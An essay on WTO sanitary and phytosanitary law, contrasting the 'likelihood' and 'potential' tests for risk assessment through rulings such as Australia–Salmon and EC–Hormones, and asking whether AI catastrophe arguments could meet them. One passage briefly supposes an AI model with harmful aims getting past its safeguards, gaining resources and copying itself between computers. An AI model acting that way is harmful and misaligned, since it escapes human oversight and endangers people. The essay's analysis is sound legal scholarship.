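# Likelihood versus mere possibility in WTO risk assessment, and whether AI catastrophe arguments could meet the test

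## What WTO law asks of a health or quarantine restriction

The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) is the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on trade restrictions that governments adopt against pests, diseases and unsafe food. It came into force with the WTO on 1 January 1995. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. SPS measures include bans on fruit from regions with fruit flies and limits on pesticide residues in grain. A government whose exporters lose sales to such a measure can challenge it before a WTO tribunal, which then has to decide whether the restriction has enough scientific support.

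WTO tribunals have had to decide what evidence of a feared harm is enough to justify a restriction, so their rulings are relevant to arguments about AI catastrophe (harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control). Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction by AI, because the risk is not zero and the harm would be irreversible, even though scientists disagree about its probability. In Australia–Salmon (1998), the WTO's appeal tribunal faced a similar question about whether a non-zero risk is enough, and held that a quarantine assessment must evaluate how likely the harm is. The comparison is only an analogy, because the SPS Agreement does not cover AI.

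### The bargain in the SPS Agreement

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had covered health restrictions since 1948. Its Article XX(b) excused measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", so long as they did not discriminate unjustifiably or serve as disguised protection. A 1979 code added some duties on technical standards for the governments that signed it. During the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, governments worried that these rules were too loose. As other trade barriers came down, a ministry under pressure from its farmers could put health rules in their place. There is usually a real disease involved in such cases. In its introduction to the treaty, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), the WTO Secretariat describes an unneeded health restriction as "a particularly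 deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge" because of its technical complexity.

The negotiators let each WTO member choose its own level of protection. In return, members agreed to base their measures on science. Under Article 2.2 of the treaty, reproduced in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, a measure may go only as far as necessary to protect life or health, and it must be based on scientific principles. A government may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence", except under Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures where the evidence is still insufficient.

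Article 5 sets out a procedure for meeting that general requirement. Under Article 5.1, members must base their measures on "an assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances, of the risks" to life or health, and must take account of the assessment techniques that the relevant international organizations have developed. Article 5.2 lists what assessors must consider. Scientific evidence comes first, but most of the list concerns the trade and the places involved: how the goods are produced, inspected, sampled and tested; how common the pest or disease is; whether some areas are free of it; ecological conditions; and the available quarantine or other treatments.

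For risks to animals and plants only, Article 5.3 also requires assessors to consider economic factors. These are the production and sales that the country would lose if the pest got in, the cost of controlling or eradicating it, and the relative cost-effectiveness of other ways to limit the risk. They do not include sales that domestic growers would lose to cheaper imports.

A government can avoid much of this work by adopting an international standard. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes standards for food, the World Organisation for Animal Health (called the International Office of Epizootics in the treaty) for animal diseases, and the bodies of the International Plant Protection Convention for plants. A measure that conforms to one of these standards is presumed legal under Article 3.2. A stricter measure needs a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment.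 The well-known disputes therefore concern governments that went further than the international standard or acted where there was none.

A measure falls under the SPS Agreement if its purpose is to protect life or health within the member's own territory from pests, from diseases that animals or plants carry, or from specified dangers in food, drink and feed. Measures against other damage from pests are also covered. Car safety, cigarette labels and most measures against human disease fall under a separate treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, under which governments may regulate for a wider set of reasons, including national security. The SPS Agreement does not cover animal welfare, and it covers environmental protection only where the threat is a pest or disease.

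Annex A, paragraph 4 defines "risk assessment" in two ways. For pests and diseases, it means evaluating "the likelihood of entry, establishment or spread" in the importing country, together with the "associated potential biological and economic consequences". Assessors must do this "according to the sanitary or phytosanitary measures which might be applied". For food, drink and animal feed, the definition refers to potential instead of likelihood. It means the "evaluation of the potential for adverse effects on human or animal health" from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms.

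### Hazard, assessed risk and accepted risk

Suppose a country that grows mangoes is asked to admit mangoes from another country, which has a fruit fly that the first does not. The fly is the hazard, because it can ruin mangoes. To assess the risk, quarantine officials must also estimate how often the fly would arrive alive in a shipment, find a host tree and breed, and how much damage would follow. Say they conclude that unrestricted imports would start an outbreak about once in fifty years, and that cold storage before shipping would reduce this to about once in two thousand years.

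To decide how to act on those figures, the government also needs its appropriate level of protection, which Annex A, paragraph 5 leaves to the member that adopts the measure. According to a note to the paragraph, many governments refer instead to the "acceptable level of risk"; a high level of protection means a low level of accepted risk. One government might accept an outbreak every fifty years and open its market. Another, with a large mango industry, might accept no more than one in a thousand years and require the cold storage. A third might accept none and ban the fruit. All three could be acting lawfully on the same assessment, and it is not for a tribunal to judge the third too cautious.

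A government's choice of its level of protection has limits. Under Article 5.6, a measure may not restrict trade more than that level requires, taking technical and economic feasibility into account. A government that accepts one outbreak in a thousand years would therefore have trouble defending a ban if cold storage already reduced the risk to one in two thousand years. Under Article 5.5, a government may not arbitrarily treat one product more strictly than a comparable one if the difference results in discrimination or disguised protectionism.

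Arguments about imports go wrong when people confuse these ideas. An official who only points to the fly has named a hazard but has not assessed the risk. A very low tolerance for risk does not excuse a government from assessing it. A member may set its accepted risk at zero, but Article 5.1 still requires it to base a ban on an assessment of the risk that the ban is meant to remove. Conversely, the SPS Agreement does not oblige a government to restrict anything because the assessed risk is large, and the government is free to accept that risk.

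### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring WTO disputes, so an exporter that has lost a market must persuade its own government to take up the case. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the complaining government first requests consultations. The other government has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin talks. If there is no settlement within 60 days, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, for a panel, the first-instance tribunal. The defending government can block the request at one meeting, but at the next the body must establish the panel unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to. The United States blocked a Brazilian request over import duties in this way on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties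 imposed by the United States* (2026).

A panel has three members, or five if the parties agree, and citizens of the disputing countries may not serve without both sides' consent. The members are mostly trade officials, diplomats and lawyers. Few could judge a paper on fish viruses, so Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement directs panels to seek advice from experts, whom the panel chooses in consultation with the parties. The rules also allow a formal expert review group, shown as an option in the flow chart in *WTO Dispute Settlement Process*, from Austria's chamber of commerce (WKO). SPS panels have generally preferred to send written questions to several scientists individually and then question them at a meeting with both governments present. The panel makes the decision after hearing the scientists' advice, but its job is to review the government's risk assessment, not to write a new one.

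The burden of proof falls first on the complainant. In EC–Hormones (1998), the dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body (the standing appeal tribunal) held that the defending government must respond only once the complaining government has made a *prima facie* case, meaning evidence and argument strong enough to win if the other side offers no answer. For a claim under Article 5.1, the complainant has to show that there is no proper risk assessment or that the measure is not based on one. It does not have to prove that its product is safe. The panel may not fill gaps in the complainant's case. In Japan–Agricultural Products (1999), the Appellate Body reversed a finding that the panel had based on its experts' advice, because the United States, the complainant, had never argued the point. Once a panel finds a breach, the breach is presumed to harm other members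 under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, and the government that committed it must rebut that presumption.

Either party can appeal, but only on points of law. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the reports, again unless every member objects. According to WKO, the process from panel to adoption takes up to nine months without an appeal and twelve with one, but disputes over science have regularly taken longer. The losing government is supposed to withdraw or correct its measure. If the two sides disagree about whether it has, a compliance panel decides, made up of the original panelists where possible. As a last resort, the Dispute Settlement Body can authorize the winner to suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs.

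Panel and appeal reports bind the parties once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts them (Taubman 2004, *The Process*), but they bind no one else. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the treaties, and members keep the right to adopt authoritative interpretations. Still, panels usually follow earlier rulings, and governments argue their cases expecting them to. In US–Stainless Steel (2008), the Appellate Body held that a tribunal should answer the same legal question in the same way unless it has cogent reasons not to, but the United States has never accepted this.

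### Appeals in late 2026

The WTO has no working Appellate Body for now because the United States, over objections of this kind, blocked new appointments until too few members remained to hear a case. EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) dates the loss of guaranteed access to binding two-stage dispute settlement to 11 December 2019. All seven seats are now empty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling them, and the United States refused again. According to the WTO, the United States maintains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that are not in the treaties. It had listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 at the October meeting. Members are discussing reform, including a proposal to make panel reports final. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of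 WTO Dispute Settlement*, expected the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years.

Panels still hear disputes, but the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore block adoption by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States did this in February 2026 after a panel ruled on its clean-energy tax credits, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

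A group of members that does not include the United States has set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree to take appeals against each other to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement had 62 members accounting for 60.4% of world trade, according to European Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

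The leading interpretations of the SPS Agreement are therefore all at least seven years old. The Appellate Body last ruled on the treaty in April 2019, in a dispute over South Korea's restrictions on Japanese food after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and panels still rely on its rulings. Whether a new dispute could get a binding appeal depends on the parties. Canada and Australia, the parties to the salmon case, both belong to the interim arrangement and could appeal the same dispute today, but Japan and the United States, the parties to the 2003 apples case, could not count on a binding appeal.

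## Deciding which legal test applies

Only the pest-and-disease half of the SPS definition of risk assessment requires an evaluation of likelihood. The food half refers to "potential" instead, and the rules for most other trade restrictions contain neither word. Whether a government has enough evidence therefore depends on which rule its restriction falls under.

### Two tests in one definition

Which part of the definition applies depends on what the government is trying to prevent, so the same product can fall under either. If a government restricts raw chicken to keep a poultry virus out of domestic flocks, officials must evaluate the likelihood that the virus will enter, become established or spread. If it restricts raw chicken to stop diners catching salmonella, they must evaluate the potential for adverse effects on health. The Appellate Body explained in a footnote to its report, the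 WTO's *Australia* (1998), that the first part applied because Australia restricted Canadian salmon to protect its own fish from disease rather than to protect people who ate salmon.

The Appellate Body derived three requirements from that first part. Assessors must identify the diseases the government wants to keep out and the biological and economic damage they could do. They must evaluate how likely those diseases are to enter, become established or spread, and the consequences if they did. They must then evaluate that likelihood again with each available precaution in place, to determine how much it would reduce the risk.

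For food, the first panel to interpret the definition used two steps: identify any adverse effects on health, then evaluate the potential for them to occur. This half of the definition has no equivalent of the third requirement for diseases, and it does not include economic consequences. The two tests therefore differ in more than their use of "likelihood" for diseases and "potential" for food, though most of the argument has been about that difference in wording.

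### Why the Appellate Body kept them apart

That first panel, in EC–Hormones, the dispute over hormone-treated beef, described the second step as evaluating the "potential or probability" of harm. On appeal, in the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body objected to the words "or probability". It reasoned that "potential" ordinarily relates to possibility, while "probability" implies "a higher degree or a threshold of potentiality or possibility". It said that the panel, by treating the two words as interchangeable, had added a quantitative element to the definition. The Appellate Body also said that governments do not have to show a minimum magnitude of risk.

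The Appellate Body still required "potential" to mean more than theoretical uncertainty, the doubt that remains about any substance because science can never prove that it will never do harm. It said a food assessment should examine the "actual potential" for harm in the world where people live, as opposed to a laboratory. Europe's ban failed even on this reading.

Nine months later, the salmon appeal concerned the other half of the definition. The European Communities, a third party (a government with an interest in a dispute that it did not start), argued that the two halves could not require different levels of probability, because both kinds of assessment can concern human life as well as animals and plants. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in another footnote, reasoning that the negotiators had used "very different language" for the two types of assessment and that a tribunal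 should not reduce the difference. It then cited the *Concise Oxford Dictionary*, which defines "likelihood" as "probability", and held that an assessment of disease risk must evaluate probability. The definitions used by the International Office of Epizootics, the animal health organization, supported the same reading.

### Whether the difference makes sense

This is hard to fault as treaty interpretation, because lawyers presume that negotiators who put two different words in one paragraph meant two different things. But the treaty contains no explanation of why the looser word should apply to food, and the Appellate Body did not offer one.

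The salmon case also makes part of the Appellate Body's reasoning in the hormones case look weaker. In January 1998 it resisted "probability" because the word seemed to imply a threshold and a quantity. In October it held that assessors may express likelihood, which it equated with probability, in words as well as numbers, and need not establish any threshold. On that reading, asking Europe to evaluate probability for beef would not have forced anyone to produce a figure.

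The definition does not divide cases by whether human health is at stake, so the European Communities had a fair point. A quarantine rule against rabid dogs protects human life, yet it falls under the likelihood test because rabies is a disease that animals carry. A limit on an additive in cattle feed can fall under the potential test even if no person is at risk. The difference between the tests is therefore hard to justify on the ground that governments should be able to act on weaker evidence when people's health is at stake than when the threat is to fish or fruit trees.

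A single threat can also fall under both tests. A government that bans beef from a country with bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") may want both to keep the disease out of its own herds and to stop people catching the human form from food. The agent and the shipments are the same, but the first purpose calls for an evaluation of likelihood and the second only for an evaluation of potential. Even for food risks, though, the Codex Alimentarius Commission defines risk as a function of the probability of an adverse health effect and its severity. If the Appellate Body had relied on Codex in the hormones case as it relied on the animal health organization in the salmon case, it might have ended up closer to the panel's wording.

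A better defence of the distinction is that the two kinds of harm come about differently. Anyone who eats food containing an additive is almost certainly exposed to it, so the open question is whether the substance does damage at that dose. Toxicologists answer this by studying what the substance can do. With the fruit fly that threatens a mango industry, assessors can say very little about the risk from what the insect can do unless they also estimate how often it would arrive and breed.

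This works well for additives and flies, but badly for a bacterium that turns up in one egg out of many thousands. The bacterium's presence is as much a matter of chance as a fly's presence in a crate, yet the treaty groups it with the additives. The two words correspond only roughly to a real difference between kinds of harm, and it would take strong evidence from the drafting history to show that the negotiators drew the line exactly where they wanted it.

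### Health restrictions on other goods

Most goods have nothing to do with pests or food safety, so a government that restricts them to protect health usually relies on Article XX(b) of the GATT, the older exception for measures necessary to protect life or health. A government needs the exception only if it has broken another GATT rule, such as the prohibition on import bans or the duty to treat imports no worse than like domestic products. It must also prove that the exception applies, so it starts in a weaker position than under the SPS Agreement, where the burden falls first on the complainant. But Article XX(b) does not specify any form of assessment.

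EC–Asbestos (2001) is the leading case. France had banned asbestos, including the chrysotile (white asbestos) that Canada exported for use in cement products. Canada argued that the evidence did not establish a risk from those products, that the panel should have quantified the risk itself, and that France could have relied on safe working practices ("controlled use") instead of a ban.

The WTO's Appellate Body rejected all three arguments. All four scientists who advised the panel had agreed that chrysotile-cement products endanger health, and international bodies had recognized chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977. On quantification, the Appellate Body repeated its position from the hormones case that a "risk may be evaluated either in quantitative or qualitative terms." The panel had examined the kind of harm the fibres cause, which is lung cancer and mesothelioma (another cancer), and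 had found that nobody had identified a level of exposure that carries no risk of these cancers. The Appellate Body accepted this as sufficient without an estimate of expected deaths.

The asbestos case settles that a government does not need to quantify a risk, but it does not permit restrictions based only on a verbal description of danger. Asbestos had been killing people for decades, and the qualitative finding rested on a large body of evidence about its victims. The case did not address how much evidence a government needs when the harm has never occurred.

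The case depended more on whether the ban was "necessary". The Appellate Body accepted that France was entitled to choose to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, then considered whether controlled use would achieve the same result. The panel had found that even well-run controls could leave a significant residual risk, and that their effectiveness was especially doubtful for builders and people doing repairs at home. Controlled use was not an alternative to the ban because it would allow the risk to continue. The Appellate Body also repeated that a tribunal will more readily accept a measure as necessary when the interest it protects is more important, and it called the protection of life from asbestos "vital and important in the highest degree".

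France did not strictly need the exception, because the Appellate Body found that Canada had failed to prove that asbestos and its substitutes were "like" products. It held that the panel should have considered the health risk when comparing them. A dangerous product may therefore be different enough from a safe one that a country can treat it worse without breaking any rule.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or about production methods related to them. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body held that the French decree was a technical regulation but did not decide whether it complied with the agreement. The main requirement, in Article 2.2, is that a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, "taking account of the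 risks non-fulfilment ...". Legitimate objectives include protecting human health and safety.

"Non-fulfilment" means failing to achieve the objective, so the comparison is with what would happen if the government did not regulate, or regulated less strictly. When assessing those risks, a government should consider "available scientific and technical information" and other factors such as the product's intended use. In US–Tuna II (2012), a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels, the Appellate Body held that a tribunal should compare a regulation with its alternatives in light of the nature of the risks and the gravity of the consequences, so a severe harm counts for more. But Article 2.2 does not require a government to base the regulation on a risk assessment, and a complainant usually has to propose a less restrictive alternative that would achieve as much.

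### Services and security

Trade in services has its own treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its Article XIV(b) repeats the GATT exception for life and health almost word for word. Article XIV(a) adds an exception for public morals and public order, and a footnote limits the public order part to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. That phrase concerns seriousness, and no tribunal has read it as requiring an estimate of probability. In US–Gambling (2005), the United States defended its prohibition of online betting by citing fraud, money laundering and gambling by children. The Appellate Body accepted that the prohibition was necessary to protect public morals or public order, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it treated domestic betting on horse races in the same way.

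The security exceptions work differently from all of these. Under Article XXI(b) of the GATT, and a similar provision in the GATS, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. In Russia–Traffic in Transit (2019), a panel held that a tribunal decides for itself whether one of these conditions is met. If one is, the government need only show that its measure is a plausible way of protecting the interest it has named. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' claim that its steel and aluminium tariffs met the emergency condition. The United States maintains that no tribunal may review such a claim, and appealed those rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear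 the appeals.

A government that can use a security exception has to prove almost nothing about probability, but qualifying for one is difficult. A government might qualify if it fears that a hostile state will use a product for sabotage during a conflict. It probably would not qualify if it fears only that a civilian product will one day cause an accident, however terrible, because an accident is not in itself an emergency in relations between states.

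### Mexico's genetically modified corn

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) also incorporates the SPS Agreement's definition of risk assessment, in its chapter on sanitary and phytosanitary measures. In February 2023 Mexico's president issued a decree that banned genetically modified corn in tortillas and dough and called for its eventual replacement in animal feed and industrial food production. The United States challenged the decree that August.

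Mexico argued that it had chosen zero risk as its level of protection. It said that Mexicans eat large amounts of corn every day and so are unusually exposed to any toxins or contaminants in it, among which it counted transgenic proteins and residues of the herbicide glyphosate. In its report of 20 December 2024, the panel accepted that a government may choose zero risk, but it still required a risk assessment suited to the circumstances and found that Mexico did not have one. Mexico had submitted a database of scientific material without analysing it. Nobody had used the material to identify and describe particular hazards and estimate people's exposure, or to examine the assessments Mexican authorities had made when they approved genetically modified corn in earlier years. The United States, which exported $5.6 billion of corn to Mexico in 2024, won all seven of its claims, according to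 the US Trade Representative's statement *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

For risks from eating corn, the borrowed definition requires only an evaluation of the potential for harm, so Mexico lost its health argument under the looser of the two tests. Mexico had many worrying studies, but they did not amount to an evaluation of that potential. For most governments, turning studies into an assessment will matter more than having to show likelihood instead of potential.

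Two other parts of the ruling are open to criticism. The panel reasoned that, without a risk assessment, Mexico could not show that the decree rested on scientific principles, went no further than necessary or restricted trade no more than required. The USMCA sets these out as separate duties, in provisions that do not mention risk assessment. The first inference has good precedent, since the salmon panel also inferred a breach of the duty to rely on science from a missing risk assessment. The other two go further and rely heavily on one missing document. The panel also applied the chapter to the planned restrictions on feed and industrial corn, which Mexico had neither put into effect nor scheduled, reasoning that the announcement already sent a signal to the market. WTO tribunals have no obligation to follow either step.

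### Classifying a restriction on an AI model

A restriction on an advanced AI model would almost certainly fall outside the SPS Agreement, because a computer program is not a pest, a disease, or a danger in food, drink or feed. The closest case is a ban on a model because it could help someone design a crop disease. That ban would at least aim to protect plants, and in EC–Biotech (2006) a panel read the agreement's list of purposes broadly enough to cover many of the concerns about genetically modified crops. But those crops could themselves spread or end up in food. An AI model could lead to an infected field only through several human decisions, so a tribunal would have to read the treaty very broadly to cover the ban. The test from the salmon case therefore applies to AI only by analogy.

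Which rules would apply depends on how the model crosses the border. If a company ships it on a storage device or installed on a computer, it is part of a good, and a government that bans the import would have to rely on Article XX(b) or a security exception. But many models arrive as files that users download, and WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether to treat such transmissions as goods or services.

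If an AI model is part of a car, a toy or a surgical robot, a rule about how the model must perform would normally be a technical regulation under the TBT Agreement. A ban on devices whose models were trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be harder to classify. Training is a production method, and in EC–Seal Products (2014) the Appellate Body left open how closely a production method must relate to the product for the TBT Agreement to apply.

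When people use a model over the internet that runs on a foreign company's computers, the company is supplying a service across a border, so the GATS applies. The duty not to discriminate between foreign suppliers is general, but the duties to open the market and to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones apply only in sectors that the government has agreed to open. Lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that drafts contracts supplies computer services or legal ones. If the sector is open, US–Gambling suggests that a complete ban counts as a quota of zero, which the government would have to justify under Article XIV.

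A government that forbids its own companies to train a model, without affecting imports or exports, would face little legal risk under any of these treaties.

None of these rules expressly requires a government to evaluate likelihood. A government could in principle defend a restriction with a qualitative account of a serious risk and good evidence that milder measures would not contain it. But the evidence about milder measures still involves likelihood. To argue that a ban is necessary when licensing or monitoring is available, officials need some idea of how much danger would remain under each, as the panel had for controlled use of asbestos. This is close to the third requirement in the salmon case.

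### A disease or a contaminant

Anyone using the SPS definition as an analogy has to choose which half to apply. There is a case for treating AI as a contaminant. Quarantine officials usually assess a disease that already exists somewhere, so they can count infected farms and study past outbreaks. Nobody has records of earlier AI catastrophes, but researchers can study what a model is capable of and how it behaves in tests, much as toxicologists study a new additive before anyone has fallen ill from it. Some of the harms that people attribute to AI also resemble those of a contaminant, because they would come from ordinary use by many people. For example, a chatbot could gradually worsen its users' mental health.

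AI catastrophe looks more like an outbreak of the fly than like harm from the additive. People can use a dangerous model every day without a catastrophe, because several further things have to happen first. For example, a model with harmful aims, or a harmful user, might get past the model's safeguards and then gain enough access or resources to do great damage before anyone can stop it. Any of these steps might not happen, and different precautions act on different steps. Some feared systems could copy themselves from computer to computer, so "entry, establishment or spread" describes them well. The resemblance has limits, since a country can develop the dangerous model itself, and a border inspection would then achieve nothing.

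The choice of test affects how much an argument has to establish. Under the potential test, it might be enough to show, with evidence specific to the systems in question, that they could cause a catastrophe under actual conditions of use, without stating how probable it was. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument from a risk that is not zero comes closer to meeting this test, although a risk that is non-zero only because nobody can rule it out would still be theoretical uncertainty. Under the likelihood test, whoever made the argument would also have to evaluate, in words or numbers, how probable the catastrophe was and how far each restriction a government might adopt would reduce that probability.

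## Showing that a risk exists when knowledge is incomplete and experts disagree

A government first has to show that a risk exists, whether the rule calls for an evaluation of likelihood or only of potential. The leading rulings on how to show this come from the dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. Europe lost in 1998, paid for new research, adopted a second ban and returned to the Appellate Body ten years later. Both times it relied on scientific views that the main international expert committee did not share.

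### Europe's first ban

The dispute concerned six hormones that many North American cattle farmers use to make their animals grow faster. Oestradiol-17β (a form of oestrogen), progesterone and testosterone occur naturally, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. Europe restricted all six in 1981 but let its member states keep allowing five of them for growth promotion while it studied their effects. It ended that exception in 1988. Vets could still use the natural hormones as medicines where national governments allowed it.

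The ban applied to both European and imported meat, and took effect for imports at the start of 1989. The United States responded with 100% duties on about $93 million of European exports a year, according to the European Commission (2016), and withdrew them in 1996 after Europe asked for a panel to rule on them. The United States and Canada each brought a complaint against the ban that year. Codex standards allowed farmers to use five of the hormones, so Europe needed a risk assessment to justify its stricter rule.

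Europe did have risk assessments. Its own scientific committees had reported on the hormones in 1982, and JECFA, the international expert committee that advises Codex on food additives and veterinary drugs, had reported in 1988 and 1989. These reports concluded that the hormones were safe for growth promotion if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The Appellate Body held that a measure is based on an assessment, as Article 5.1 requires, only if the results reasonably support it. Europe could rely on anyone's assessment, even one its officials had not read before they adopted the ban. But these reports had found the hormones safe when used properly, so they did not support the ban.

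Europe had more helpful evidence in the monographs on the hormones that the International Agency for Research on Cancer published in 1987, and in articles and opinions by several individual scientists. The Appellate Body accepted that this material showed a general risk of cancer. But none of it covered the residues that remain in meat from treated cattle, so the Appellate Body found it relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand", according to the WTO's report on the appeal. The ban concerned the low doses in those residues, and a hormone that causes tumours at one dose may have no measurable effect at a much lower one.

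Europe had almost no evidence on MGA. It argued that MGA mimics progesterone, but it had no study of how closely the two resemble each other or of how MGA residues affect people who eat them. The United States and Canada had assessed MGA themselves but refused to share their studies, which they said were confidential. Europe still lost on this point. It might have done better to call the ban provisional and rely on Article 5.7, which applies when evidence is insufficient, but it chose not to.

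Europe's best argument concerned misuse. The reassuring studies assumed good veterinary practice, and Europe doubted that all farmers followed it. The panel dismissed this as an enforcement problem, which it considered a matter of policy, not science. The Appellate Body called excluding such risks from the outset a "fundamental legal error". If farmers might overdose their cattle, the resulting harm is part of the risk, and assessors may evaluate it even though they cannot do so in a laboratory.

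But Europe had not evaluated the risk of misuse. A committee of the European Parliament had investigated the meat trade in the late 1980s, but Europe did not give the panel the evidence the committee had heard. One paper from a scientific conference Europe held in 1995 proposed a method for analysing misuse. The paper did not apply the method to what was happening at Europe's borders or in the exporting countries, and the Appellate Body considered it "at best" the beginning of an assessment.

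Europe won one part of the appeal. The panel had thought it arbitrary to ban hormone residues in beef while allowing higher levels of natural hormones in eggs and broccoli. The Appellate Body found the comparison absurd, because regulating those foods would require a "comprehensive and massive governmental intervention in nature".

### The existence of a risk and its size

The panel had faulted Europe for lacking an "identifiable" or "scientifically identified" risk, without defining either term. In paragraph 186 of its report, the Appellate Body considered two things the panel might have meant. It agreed that a risk must be ascertainable, asking how a government could otherwise "know or demonstrate that it exists", but disagreed that a risk must reach some minimum size, because nothing in the treaty requires this.

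The requirement that a risk be ascertainable excludes theoretical uncertainty. In Japan–Apples (2003), a dispute over restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body attributed this uncertainty to "the intrinsic limits of experiments, methodologies, or instruments", a definition that Gruszczynski quotes in *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement*. This uncertainty applies to bread as much as to hormone-treated beef, so it gives governments no reason to ban one and not the other.

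Whether a risk is ascertainable or merely theoretical therefore does not depend on its size. If good studies show that a preservative kills one consumer in ten million, a government may act on them. If a minister fears that a new sweetener could poison half the population, but can say in support only that nobody has proved otherwise, the scale of the feared harm does not make up for the lack of evidence that the risk exists.

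Under current WTO law, a very small risk can be the subject of a valid assessment and still be too small to support a strict measure, because tribunals compare the size of the risk with the measure. In Japan–Apples, the Appellate Body upheld a finding that Japan's restrictions were out of proportion to the risk shown by the evidence. The panel had called that risk "negligible", a word that one of its experts used for a likelihood between zero and one in a million. Gruszczynski objects that a government with the right to choose its own level of protection should decide which risks are too small to act on. He has a point, since a country that accepts no risk will not accept a risk of one in a million.

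### Dr Lucier's estimate

The one-in-a-million figure in the hormones case came from Dr Lucier, a scientist who advised the panel. He told a meeting in February 1997 that about 110,000 of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from all sources outside the body, including eggs, plants and fungi. He estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens for growth, if farmers used the drugs as prescribed.

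The Appellate Body noted that, if Dr Lucier's estimate was realistic, up to 371 of the European Union's then 371 million people could get cancer. But the estimated rate applied only to women, so about 190 cases, spread over the women's lifetimes, would be closer.

The panel had dismissed the estimate as "a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million". If it thought one in a million was too small to count, it was requiring risks to have a minimum size, and the Appellate Body was right to object. A more reasonable version of the panel's complaint is that the range starts at zero, so the estimate is compatible with there being no risk at all. Its upper limit indicates only how large any risk could be. The Appellate Body did not discuss this version.

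The estimate also did not fail merely because other scientists disagreed with it. The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment may set out both mainstream and dissenting views and need not follow the majority. It said that most governments follow mainstream opinion most of the time, but an equally responsible government may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Relying on such an opinion does not by itself mean that the assessment fails to support the measure, especially where the danger is to life and appears clear and imminent. Under this rule, a minority position does not automatically lose when experts are split, as they are over AI.

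Dr Lucier had neither carried out nor supervised any study of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle, which weakened the basis for his estimate. The studies that found the hormones safe had dealt with those residues, and the Appellate Body concluded that his single opinion was "not reasonably sufficient to overturn" their findings.

The word "overturn" is odd here, because a government that may rely on a minority view should not also have to show that the view defeats the majority's. Gruszczynski thinks the Appellate Body rejected the estimate because it was not specific enough, which left open how good minority science has to be. He reports a criticism that demanding specific evidence may shut out dissenters altogether, because their evidence is usually suggestive rather than definite. He also cites law professor Alan Sykes's opposite worry that, without some standard of quality, a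 government could always find an expert to support it.

Nobody could detect an effect as small as the one Dr Lucier described by counting patients. If each of a million women has an 11% chance of breast cancer, the number of cases in the group has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.11 × 0.89), or about 313. One extra case would be undetectable against that variation. Anyone who wants to show such an effect has to do so indirectly, from measurements of residues, experiments on cells and animals, and a calculation that connects them, as Europe tried to do the second time.

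### Europe's second ban

Europe commissioned 17 new studies, conducted between 1998 and 2001. A committee that advised the European Commission on veterinary measures reviewed them along with other research in opinions of 1999, 2000 and 2002. In 2003 Europe adopted a new directive, which permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones. The United States and Canada had by then raised tariffs on European goods with the WTO's authorization, and they refused to lower them, so this time Europe brought the complaint. A panel found that the new permanent ban also lacked a proper risk assessment, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in October 2008 (WTO, *United States*, 2008).

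The scientists disagreed most about whether oestradiol is genotoxic, meaning that it damages cells' genetic material. If it is, even a small dose might start a tumour, so there might be no safe level. The European committee concluded that oestradiol is genotoxic and that no safe level could be set.

The scientists who advised the panel disagreed about the evidence that oestradiol is genotoxic in living animals. Dr Boobis saw no good evidence of this, while Dr Guttenplan pointed to a study of mutations in mouse skin and thought the evidence had become much stronger. Europe assumed that there was no safe threshold, while the United States and Canada assumed that there was one and that the levels in meat fell below it. Dr Cogliano said that nobody had demonstrated either position.

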